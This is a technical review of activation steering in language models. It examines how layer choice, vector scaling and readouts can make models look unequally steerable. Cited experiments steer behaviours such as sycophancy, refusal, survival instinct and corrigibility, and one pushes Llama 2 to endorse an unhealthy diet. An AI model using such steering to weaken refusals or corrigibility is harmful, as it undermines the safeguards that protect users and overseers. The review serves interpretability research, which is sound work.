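# When Tuning Choices Look Like Differences Between Models in Interpretability Research

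## How a steering experiment compares two models

Interpretability research studies how an AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often compare two language models by applying the same intervention to both and measuring what changes. They may conclude that one model represents a concept more strongly or responds less to the intervention. That conclusion may be right, but the intervention may also have been stronger in one model than in the other, even when every number in the method section is the same for both.

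This report mainly concerns activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Where the vector is added helps explain how two models can receive different doses of steering under identical instructions.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream at any layer as the sum of the token's embedding (the list of numbers that first represents it) and everything that earlier layers have added. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector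 that a researcher adds at layer 13 can reach every later layer. The stream's length, ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is easy to overlook, but it causes much of the trouble in comparing models.

The vector itself usually comes from a subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked with two-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. At a chosen layer L they recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged over all the questions:

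v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here D is the set of questions, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are its two answers, and a_L is the activation at layer L. The question is the same in both recordings, so most of what it contributes cancels. What remains, if all goes well, is the direction that separates sycophantic answers from the others. The researcher then adds this vector to the stream while the model answers something new:

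h′ = h + αv

α is the steering coefficient, or raw strength, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues presented Llama 2 7B with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With α = 2, the model called it a great idea, and with α = −2, it warned about sugar, calories and fat.

Researchers comparing two models cannot use the same steering vector in both. The models' residual streams may have different widths, and even when the widths match, a given coordinate need not represent the same thing in both models. Researchers therefore compute a separate vector for each model, using the same method and often the same value of α.

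### What the researcher has to choose

The recipe has at least six ingredients, and each can differ between two studies that describe their method in the same words.

The first choice is which data to build the vector from. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs that differ in a single letter. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, averaged the activations on sentences about a concept such as Paris and subtracted a neutral baseline. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, subtracted activations on either text that shows the opposite concept or text that the model produced from an empty prompt. These procedures yield vectors of different lengths and directions, and the direction can determine the result. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, asked open models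 to sort hospital discharge notes into 17 disease groups and steered the models towards the correct group. They compared two vectors in Qwen3-8B-Base on the same notes, at the same layer and with a coefficient of 30. A plain difference of means lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.005, while a vector built with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many) raised it by 0.038.

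The next choice is which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the useful layers lie in narrow bands that differ between models.

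The coefficient α multiplies v, so the added vector is |α| times as long as v. When v is a difference of means, its length depends on the data. Only some researchers rescale v to length 1 first, so a coefficient of 2 can produce added vectors of very different lengths.

Token positions also matter, because researchers can add a vector at one token or at hundreds. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Tan and colleagues used the same method but added the vector only at the last token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every position of the prompt.

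The comparison also depends on the readout, the measure of behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter that matches the behaviour and, for free text, a GPT-4 score from 1 to 10. Tan and colleagues used the difference between the two letters' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The two measures rank answers identically, but only the probability has a ceiling. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of answers that show a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63. It raised the probability of refusal only from 0.78 to 0.86, but no intervention could have added more than 0.22. The ceiling alone can therefore make two models with different starting probabilities look unequally steerable.

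The last part of the experiment is a coherence check, which tests whether the steered model still works. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients made the text worse, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited the range. They also gave the steered model ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found little loss in performance. Passing some tests does not guarantee good results on others, as *How Far Can You Steer?* showed: steered models that passed its chosen capability tests could still get worse at plain text prediction or school mathematics.

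Besides these six choices, a steering experiment involves smaller ones that few readers would think to ask about. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the direction from the last real token of each text, but scaled the coefficient by the average norm of the residual stream over all positions, including the padding that fills out short texts in a batch. The steering strength could therefore depend on how long the other texts in the batch were.

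### The dose-response curve

A single coefficient gives a single effect. A researcher who repeats the measurement over a range of strengths gets a dose-response curve instead. Tan and colleagues did this with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope "steerability". Over a wider range a straight line will not do, since an effect that starts from a baseline and approaches a ceiling has to bend. Pharmacologists have a standard formula for this shape:

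r(c) = r0 + (rmax − r0) · c^k / (c^k + EC50^k)

Here c is the strength of the intervention and r(c) is the response. The response is r0 without intervention and approaches rmax as c grows. EC50 is the strength that produces half of the maximal effect. The exponent k sets the steepness of the curve. At twice the EC50, a model reaches 67% of the maximal effect if k = 1, 80% if k = 2 and 94% if k = 4. *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves* applies the same formula, with different symbols, to gene expression.

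For steering, a natural choice of c is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

c = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Wu and colleagues scale the steering vector to length 1 and add c‖h‖ times the result, so in any model c = 0.10 means an addition one tenth as long as the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same fraction because one fixed coefficient could be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Other common units are possible.

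The curve shows both potency and efficacy. Potency is how little strength an effect requires, so a lower EC50 means higher potency. Efficacy is the largest effect that any strength can reach. Ezzine, Gale and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, note that people often confuse the two, and they illustrate the difference with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A reaches half of its own maximum effect at a lower dose than drug B does, so A is more potent. But B has a higher maximum effect, so it has greater efficacy. Someone who tested both only at a low dose could easily rank A above B by mistake for a patient who needs a large effect.

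Steering curves often rise and then fall, which the formula does not predict. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the better of the two vectors that Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.006 at a coefficient of 3, by 0.017 at 10 and by 0.038 at 30, but by only 0.003 at 100. Wu and colleagues found the same inverted U when they steered towards concepts. The curves fall because a strong push also disturbs everything else that the stream carries, including what the model needs to form a sentence and follow the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show mathematically that when the added vector swamps the rest, the output hardly depends on the prompt. In some of their experiments, the most probable next token became a dash or a full stop, and text made of dashes scores low for nearly any target, including sycophancy and Paris.

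So the formula describes at best the rising part of the curve, and a real model may never reach rmax while its text is still readable. In practice, efficacy has to mean the largest effect at or below the highest tolerated strength. That strength is the strongest intervention that keeps the loss of coherence or capability within a limit the researcher sets in advance, so efficacy depends partly on the choice of limit.

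### Two identical models that look different

Suppose two models, A and B, respond identically to relative strength, with EC50 = 0.10, k = 2, and the same r0 and rmax. They differ only in the typical length of the residual stream at the steered layer, which is 50 in A and 200 in B. A researcher steers each model with a vector of length 1 and a coefficient of 10.

In A the relative strength is 10/50 = 0.20, which produces 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.04/0.05, or 80% of the maximal effect. In B the relative strength is 10/200 = 0.05, which produces 0.0025/0.0125, or 20%. If the behaviour appears in 10% of answers without steering and in 90% at most, the researcher will see it in 74% of A's answers and 26% of B's. A paper based on this one coefficient would report a large difference between models that respond identically to the same relative strength.

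Other coefficients give other gaps:

| Coefficient | Relative strength in A | Relative strength in B | Share of maximal effect in A | Share of maximal effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 14% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 94% | 50% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 98% | 80% |

The gap is widest at a coefficient of 10 and shrinks on both sides of it, but the ratio of A's effect to B's is greatest at the lowest coefficient, where it is about 14. The table also leaves out degradation, which could make the artefact favour B instead of A. If text from both models became incoherent at a relative strength of 0.5, then at a coefficient of 40 model A would produce nonsense while B reached 80% of its maximum, and the researcher would report that B was more steerable.

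A fourfold gap in length is realistic. *Deep Noir* (2026) gives lengths of roughly 200 to 800 for the middle layers of models with about a billion parameters, depending on the architecture and the layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a larger gap using a stand-in for stream length, the typical length of the difference between disease groups. It was 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. A raw dose that steered the Qwen model changed 13 of 1,624 answers in the Gemma model, about as many as a random vector did (12). That result alone would have suggested that Gemma could not be steered. When they set the dose in proportion to Gemma's own scale, 118 answers changed, and the share of diagnoses in the correct group rose by 0.0123, close to the 0.0111 they measured in Qwen. The increase from 13 changed answers to 118 is stronger evidence than the similarity of the two gains, which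 deserves little weight because the Gemma gain fell short of conventional significance (p = 0.08).

### Three different claims

"Model B is harder to steer than model A" can mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

It can mean that B needs more strength for the same effect, which is a claim about potency. This claim holds even for the identical models. In raw units A's EC50 is 5 and B's is 20, so B needs four times the coefficient. That is useful to someone setting the coefficient, but it doesn't measure how the two models respond to a push of a given relative size. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured raw half-maximal strengths in chat that ran from about 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B to about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B, and declined to compare them across models because each is in its own model's units.

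A smaller steering effect in B can also mean that steering can't move B as far as A at any coefficient, which is a claim about efficacy. Raising the coefficient tests this. If B catches up with A, the difference was one of potency. If B's curve flattens or its text breaks down before it catches up, there is a case for lower efficacy. Changing the coefficient's units can't raise B's maximum effect, but a poor steering vector or a readout with little room above the baseline can lower it.

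The remaining possibility is that B produces the behaviour by a different mechanism. This is usually the most interesting claim, but a steering curve is weaker evidence for it than for the others. Pharmacology has a similar problem. According to the *potency* entry in the glossary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), two drugs can be equally potent even though one binds its target more tightly and the other has a greater effect once bound. Equal measurements can therefore have different causes. A shared mechanism can also produce different measurements, as it does in A and B.

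Opposite signs in a steering effect are better evidence that two models differ than a difference in size, because rescaling the steering strength by a positive factor cannot turn an increase into a decrease. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a reversal. Within the range where each model's response was roughly proportional to steering strength, steering along a fitted direction raised the decision margin in three Qwen models, with slopes between 0.030 and 0.079, and lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B, with a slope of −0.045. A mismatch of scale cannot explain this reversal, but the result does not yet establish a different mechanism, because a direction that captured the wrong thing in Llama could also produce it.

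Published sweeps can leave all three readings open. In *FineSteer* (2026), Llama3's performance rose steadily as the strength setting went from 1.5 to 4.0. Qwen2.5 scored near zero at 1.5, held fairly steady between 2.0 and 3.0, and deteriorated sharply beyond that. The paper suggests that the architectures may have "distinct tolerance levels" for steering. Part of the contrast could arise because the same setting has a different relative strength in each model. But a change of scale only shifts a curve along a logarithmic axis without compressing it, so it would not easily explain why Qwen2.5's performance rises, levels off and collapses over the same range in which Llama3's only rises. The models may also differ in some real way, but "tolerance" could refer to a difference in potency, efficacy or mechanism.

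Researchers disagree about how much of a difference between models usually remains after calibration. One view is that many reported differences come from uncalibrated settings and disappear once researchers match the strength and choose the layer on held-out data. Another is that models still differ after calibration, in ways that no choice of units removes. A third is that the effect at one setting cannot show what differs, so researchers have to compare whole curves across settings before they can say which kind of difference they have found.

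## The view that many reported differences come from uncalibrated settings

To support the first of these views, researchers have to show both that ordinary settings deliver unequal doses and that these doses, rather than the models themselves, produce the differences that papers report.

The same steering coefficient can have a much stronger effect in one model than in another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller than two other models did, although the vectors were built by the same method. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers moral reasoning, used a coefficient of 2 in a Llama model and 60 in a Qwen model. Both gave the same strength relative to the residual stream and, according to the paper, the same qualitative effects. The Qwen model ran in a compressed 4-bit format, and its residual stream at layer 10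 had a length of about 430, against about 50 in uncompressed models. The paper attributes this gap to the compression. Whatever the cause, a coefficient of 60 amounted to 0.14 of the stream's length, and an uncompressed model of the same architecture would reach that ratio with a coefficient of 7. Using 60 in that uncompressed model would add a vector longer than the stream.

That is good evidence that raw coefficients mislead. But effects that match "qualitatively" may still differ substantially in size, so we can't learn much from it about how much difference remains once the doses match. To find out, a researcher has to use ordinary settings to produce a difference between models, correct the settings, and see whether the difference goes away.

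### A rise with model size

Wu and colleagues did this with concept steering. In the same wider study, they found that claims about number neurons and language-specific neurons also depended on analysis choices. The study covers 17 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The main steering comparison uses five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

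For each concept, Wu and colleagues built a direction from a few short sentences, some of which named the concept ("We flew into Paris in spring") while others only described it. They then steered the models with what they regard as a default pipeline. They left each vector at its natural length, multiplied it by the same coefficient in every model, added it at a fixed layer, and measured how much more probable the first token of the target word became. This gain rose with each increase in model size from 0.6B to 14B, and someone could have reported from this result alone that steerability emerges with scale.

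The vector added to produce that rise ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the length of the residual stream across the five models, with no clear relation to model size.

Wu and colleagues then set the strength relative to the stream and made the test stricter. A concept such as Paris now passed only if steering towards it raised its words relative to those of a control concept such as Tokyo, steering towards the control did the reverse, and random directions did neither. They first ran this test at one hand-picked setting, with a layer two thirds of the way up the model and an added vector as long as the stream. Later they chose the layer and strength using three quarters of the concepts and measured the effect on the remaining quarter, rotating the split until every concept had been in the test quarter.

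| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, hand-picked setting | Pass rate, held-out selection | Mean effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The last column gives the average gain in log-probability of the target words over the control words. At the hand-picked setting, steering looks erratic and seems to fail in the larger models. With held-out selection, it works in all five models. Wu and colleagues regressed the effect on the logarithm of model size and found a slope of +0.31 per doubling (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). So the same five models can appear to gain steerability with size, lose it, or do neither, depending on choices that could be described in one sentence of a method section.

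This is an impressive demonstration, but it is weaker than it looks at several points.

The interval doesn't rule out a real rise with model size. From 0.6B to 14B is about 4.5 doublings, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to the effect, about a third of the smallest model's effect. Wu and colleagues call the test underpowered and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. Their interval also understates the uncertainty about model size in general, because they resampled the concepts but kept the same five models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five separately trained models provide little evidence about a trend when the effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between neighbouring sizes.

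The two columns of pass rates differ in more than the operating point, so comparing them needs care. The hand-picked rates seem to come from an initial set of eight concepts, and the held-out rates come from 24. With eight concepts, one concept moves the rate by 0.125, and the standard error is 0.18 for a model with a true rate of one half, so some of the erratic pattern is probably noise. Wu and colleagues warn that the two columns are not comparable point for point. They also found that every model did best at about 0.8 of its depth, so the hand-picked layer was too shallow for all five. That was the deepest layer they searched, so the best layer may be deeper still. Using a poor layer for every model makes steering look worse than it is, but it less obviously explains differences between sizes.

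Another difficulty is that held-out selection chose strengths by their log-probability contrast, which can be large even when the text is useless. In a sample of text from Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris direction at a relative strength of 0.20 turned a story about a garden into a fluent one about a Parisian street, but at 0.35 the model wrote "Parisian Parisian Parisian". The Qwen3 search covered five strengths from 0.25 to 4, and four of them are above 0.35, as is the hand-picked one. The strength at which text collapses varies between concepts and presumably between models. The selected strengths are comparable as points where the contrast peaks, but they may be above the highest tolerated strength.

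#### Which correction removed the rise

The effect rose at every step across the five model sizes, while the dose (the injected fraction) went up and down. If unequal doses had produced the rise by themselves, we would expect the effect to go up and down with the dose, so at least one other factor must have contributed.

Wu and colleagues used a factor decomposition, varying the suspected causes of the apparent rise separately. They tested all four combinations of raw or relative strength with fixed or held-out operating points on the same 24 concepts. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 with raw strength and a fixed point (interval −0.02 to +0.62), and +0.31 with relative strength and held-out points (interval −2.87 to +4.05). They conclude that the apparent rise occurs only when raw units, the first-token readout and a fixed operating point are used together.

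The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. All four combinations used the stricter readout, the contrast between target and control words. The raw, fixed combination therefore shows that this readout alone is just enough to make the trend non-significant. No combination kept the first-token readout while correcting the units or the operating point, so the decomposition does not show that either correction would have been enough.

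Calibration did not flatten the slope either. The estimate was slightly higher with both corrections than with neither, and the main change was that the interval became about ten times as wide. With an interval from −2.87 to +4.05, almost any trend would be non-significant. Wu and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to using three test prompts per concept instead of the six in the main analysis. That may be part of the reason, but the raw, fixed combination comes from the same experiment and has a narrow interval.

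The rise was an artefact of the pipeline in the sense that it disappeared when the pipeline changed. It is still unclear how much of the rise came from the strength of the intervention, and the readout may have mattered more.

#### Did anyone make the claim?

Wu and colleagues assembled the raw pipeline themselves. They describe the rise as "a natural default, not an established claim" and write that the steering literature does not claim that steerability emerges with scale. If so, the experiment gives the view only limited support, because it would show that a careless researcher could report a false difference but not that any researcher has.

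But at least two papers had made the claim. The abstract of *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports, from an analysis of hundreds of concepts, that "newer, larger models are more steerable". The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026, and UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* repeats the finding for a general audience. A trend across models that are both newer and larger cannot separate the effect of recency from the effect of size. Wu and colleagues' experiment also leaves open whether the trend would hold in different units, because they did not rerun that study.

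The other paper, Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is easier to assess. Billa steered five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and reported that the average effect grew about 3.4-fold from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like Wu and colleagues' raw pipeline, the method used a difference vector at its natural length and measured the probability of a single target token, but Billa did search over layers. The average gains in probability, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. All of the net increase lies between the two smallest models, at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The 3.4-fold figure therefore depends on the smallest model's weak result, and would be fragile even if the doses were equal.

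In Billa's data, natural vector lengths also varied widely within one model, from 2.4 to 149 across ten concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The two shortest vectors belonged to the two concepts that barely steered. Those vectors also pointed in poor directions, since the target word ranked 15,198th and 220,916th among the tokens they promoted. Without rescaling the vectors and repeating the test, we can't tell whether the low dose, the poor direction, or both caused the weak steering.

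### Feature activations that differ 160-fold

Steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offers a cleaner case for the view, since the effect of changing only the strength is easy to see. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) tried to steer small models towards medical, financial or legal text. They scored every SAE feature from 0 to 1 by how much more strongly it fired on text from the target domain than on Wikipedia text. While the model wrote, they added α times the score to each feature and turned the edited features back into an activation.

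Setting α = 5 worked well in GPT-2 but had no visible effect in Gemma-3-1B. When asked for financial text, Gemma continued a story about driving to a funeral. At α = 500, the same features and method produced text about companies, a four-year agreement and a net profit of $4.7 million.

The cause is the difference in feature scale. Active features have an average value of 1.792 in the GPT-2 autoencoder and about 280 in the Gemma-3-1B autoencoder, roughly 160 times as large. A coefficient of 5 therefore adds 2.8 times the typical activation to the best feature in GPT-2, but less than 2% of the typical activation in Gemma-3-1B. Even a coefficient of 50 did not change the medical score of Gemma's text.

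Joshi and colleagues propose to rescale the coefficient in proportion:

α_m = (α_ref / z̄_ref) · z̄_m = (5 / 1.792) · z̄_m ≈ 2.79 · z̄_m

Here z̄_m is the average nonzero feature activation in model m, and the reference values come from GPT-2. With z̄_m = 280 the rule gives about 780. Their table has 792, which corresponds to an average of 284. They describe 500 in the text as the calibrated strength for Gemma-3-1B, but their table lists it as the best value in a search. To test the rule, they compared it with a search over many strengths. The gain in the table below is the increase in domain score, which measures how closely the generated text resembles real passages from the domain.

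| Model | Best strength in the search | Strength from the rule | Gain at the best strength | Gain at the rule's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the rule recovers at least 93% of the best gain in every model, and that much of the apparent instability of SAE steering across models comes from mismatched scales. The table's four rows provide fewer than four independent tests of the rule. GPT-2 supplied the reference values, so its row cannot test the rule, and Pythia's row is a weak test because its features have nearly the same scale as GPT-2's. The 93% comes from GPT-2, where both strengths are 5, so something other than strength, such as randomness in the generated text, must explain the gap between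 0.241 and 0.224.

For the two remaining models, both Gemma, the rule overshot the best strength by 58% in one and undershot it by 41% in the other. It still lost at most 3% of the gain, so the dose-response curve must be broad at the top. A rough calibration may therefore be enough for comparing models, although a hundredfold error in the coefficient made a steerable model seem not to respond.

The differences that remain after calibration vary by topic. The gains in the table match those for medical text, where the four models end up close together. At each model's best strength, the gains for financial text ran from 0.140 in Pythia-70M to 0.402 in Gemma-3-1B, and those for legal text from 0.091 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.406 in GPT-2. Calibration removed one complete failure but left a more than fourfold difference in the legal domain. Some of the remaining differences may come from the autoencoders,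 since each model had a different one. When Joshi and colleagues gave GPT-2 a wider autoencoder, its financial gain fell from 0.312 to 0.190.

Steering also made the text less fluent. At the strengths that maximise the domain score, it substantially raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model. Two weaker methods preserved fluency much better but barely shifted the text towards the target topic. The steered text was also repetitive, and in GPT-2's financial text only 7.8% of two-word sequences were distinct. For medical text, the calibrated GPT-2 and Gemma-3-1B had almost the same gain in domain score (0.237 and 0.238), but 38% of two-word sequences were distinct in GPT-2's text and 58% in Gemma's. A comparison that held the loss of fluency constant, instead of maximising the score, could therefore rank the models differently.

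All four models are small by current standards, with 70 million to 2.6 billion parameters, but the arithmetic of mismatched scales does not depend on model size.

### A decline measured at one strength

The third case is a published difference that nobody has yet recalibrated. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report that steering weakens as models grow, the opposite of the trend in Wu and colleagues' raw pipeline. They applied the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, using two-choice questions about whether to refuse a harmful request. In each model they tried every layer, adding the vector in one run and subtracting it in another, and recorded how much the rate of refusing answers changed. The largest change shrank with model size, and they fitted an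 exponential curve to it:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The predictions are:

- 7B: 0.081 + 2.4 · 0.0529 ≈ 0.21
- 13B: 0.081 + 2.4 · 0.0043 ≈ 0.09
- 70B: 0.081 + 2.4 · 0.0000000000002 ≈ 0.08

Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, the curve falls by only 0.01. The formula has too little support to be called a "scaling law". It has three adjustable numbers, and Ali and colleagues fitted it to three models. Such a curve can usually pass through three declining points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the shape is right. The formula also fails outside the range of the data. If y is a change in the proportion of answers, it cannot exceed 1, but the formula gives more than 1 for any model below about 2.3 billion parameters.

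The decline itself doesn't depend on the formula. At the strength Ali and colleagues used, no single layer of the 70B model changed refusal as much as the best layer of the 7B model did. They swept the layers, so one badly matched layer cannot explain this. They picked the best layer using the same questions on which they report the effect, but that should favour deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. It would therefore make a decline look smaller.

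They did not sweep the strength, so unequal doses could explain the difference between models. They scaled each steering vector to the average length of the difference vectors in that model, which does not fix its length relative to the residual stream. If all three models respond identically to relative strength and all three doses lie well below the EC50, the effect is roughly proportional to c^k, in the notation of the dose-response formula. The fitted effect falls by a factor of 2.6 from 7B to 70B. With k = 2, a relative strength 1.6 times lower in the 70B model would explain the whole decline. With k = 1, it would have to be 2.6 times lower. The relative strength of the raw vectors differed by a factor of 2.25 in Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 models, so a difference of about the required size would not be unusual.

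Ali and colleagues instead suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after the point where it enters. If so, the decline would reflect a real difference between the models and could appear even at equal relative strength. Their data fit this explanation and the unequal-dose explanation equally well, and neither explanation settles whether the models differ in potency or efficacy. These results also concern only refusal, where subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it at every size, possibly because safety training had already pushed the models close to full refusal. The room left for steering may also differ between the three sizes.

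Wu and colleagues cite this decline alongside their own rise and argue that an unnormalised recipe can produce either. That is true, but it makes the view harder to test. If unequal doses can explain a rise and a decline equally well, neither is evidence for the view until someone measures the doses and finds that they change in the same direction as the effects. They did in the SAE experiments but not, or not in any simple way, in the Qwen3 comparison. The relative strengths for Llama 2 are still missing.

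The rest of Wu and colleagues' data is the closest thing to a recalibrated version of Ali and colleagues' comparison, and it offers little support for the calibration view. With relative strength and held-out selection, the mean effect was 11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen3 it fell from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B. These are different models, steered towards concepts instead of refusal, but the larger ones again showed smaller effects, as Ali and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues rightly decline to infer a trend from these numbers. For models of 24B and above, they searched only two layers and three strengths, none below 0.5, while the search for the smaller Qwen3 models also included 0.25. If large models respond best to low strengths, the coarser search would have missed their peak and made them look less steerable. Numerical precision is a less likely explanation,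 since the 32B model gave effects of 4.9 and 4.3 at two levels of precision.

Scaling up the steering vector and checking for lost capabilities would separate these possibilities, and it would take little compute. Ali and colleagues list this experiment among their next steps.

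## The view that models still differ after calibration

Researchers can test the opposing view by tuning the layer and strength separately for each model, which removes differences in potency. Any remaining difference must come from efficacy, mechanism, or a vector or readout that works worse in one model.

Two studies of this kind, and a third that matches relative strength instead, report large differences between models. Pinto's finding that model families differ in how far their EC50 shifts also fits this view, as does a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's resistance to steering. But judging these two findings requires whole curves and comparisons across layers.

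### Methods that fail at every setting tried

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tested these methods on a handful of models.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the model's final next-token probabilities with those an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has grown in between. It does this without adding a vector. The DoLa paper had reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat plausible falsehoods. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy in three.

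DoLa adds no vector, so the length of the residual stream cannot explain this spread. But DoLa has a cutoff that excludes improbable tokens, and changing it affects scores. Llama 3 70B scored 35% without DoLa, 28% at the developers' cutoff of 0.1, and 35% at a cutoff of 0, so tuning removed the apparent harm but produced no gain. Llama 1 7B scored 25% at a cutoff of 0.1 and improved only after tuning. OLMo 7B started at 25% and gained nothing, so a low starting score doesn't explain Llama 1's gain. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the developers' scoring had favoured long answers. Correcting it roughly halved Llama 1's gain on one of the test's other measures.

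The remaining two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model given several countries paired with their capitals will usually complete the next pair correctly, and the aim is to get the same answer without the examples. For a function vector, the researcher ranks the model's attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) by how well each restores the right answer in a prompt with uninformative examples. The researcher then sums the average outputs of the top n heads to form the vector, and adds λ times this vector to the stream at one layer. For a task vector, the researcher takes the stream at one layer of a prompt with examples and puts it in place of the stream in a prompt without them, so there is no strength to set.

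Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, eight values of n from 2 to 1,024, and eight values of λ from 0.5 to 64. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, and compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model and task combinations that passed each level.

| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
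|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original n and λ | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, search over layers | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

This table can support both views. At the 90% level, function vectors fell short in 80% of combinations with the original settings and in 48% after the search, so settings accounted for two fifths of the failures and the other three fifths remained.

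Those remaining failures are hard to attribute to tuning. The search covers 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and Da Silva and colleagues report the best setting's results on the same 50 word pairs they used to find it. This probably inflates the successes, but it makes the failures more convincing, because the method fell short even at its best setting. The failures therefore support a claim about efficacy, but only for that method in that model. Function vectors worked better on average in models with post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant) than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. Anyone who tested only one of these methods would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about post-training.

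One contrast comes closer to showing a difference in mechanism. On the capitals task, GPT-J 6B nearly reached its best performance with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral-v0.3 7B showed no benefit until the vector included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the total. Adding heads usually makes the vector longer, but the search over λ covered length separately, so the information may be spread more widely in Mistral. The ranking may also have put Mistral's important heads far down the list, in which case a better ranking would shrink the contrast. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no feature that predicted where the methods fail.

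### The largest effect within a capability limit

None of these searches put a limit on the damage that steering may do. Deepanshu Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, does. It covers four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs. The procedure has four steps:

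1. Build a contrastive vector for each behaviour at every layer, using one part of the questions. Rescale the seven vectors at each layer to the same length.
2. Choose the layer on separate validation questions. Scan all layers at coefficients of +1 and −1, then test nine neighbouring layers at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. Keep the layer with the largest combined gain from steering up and steering down.
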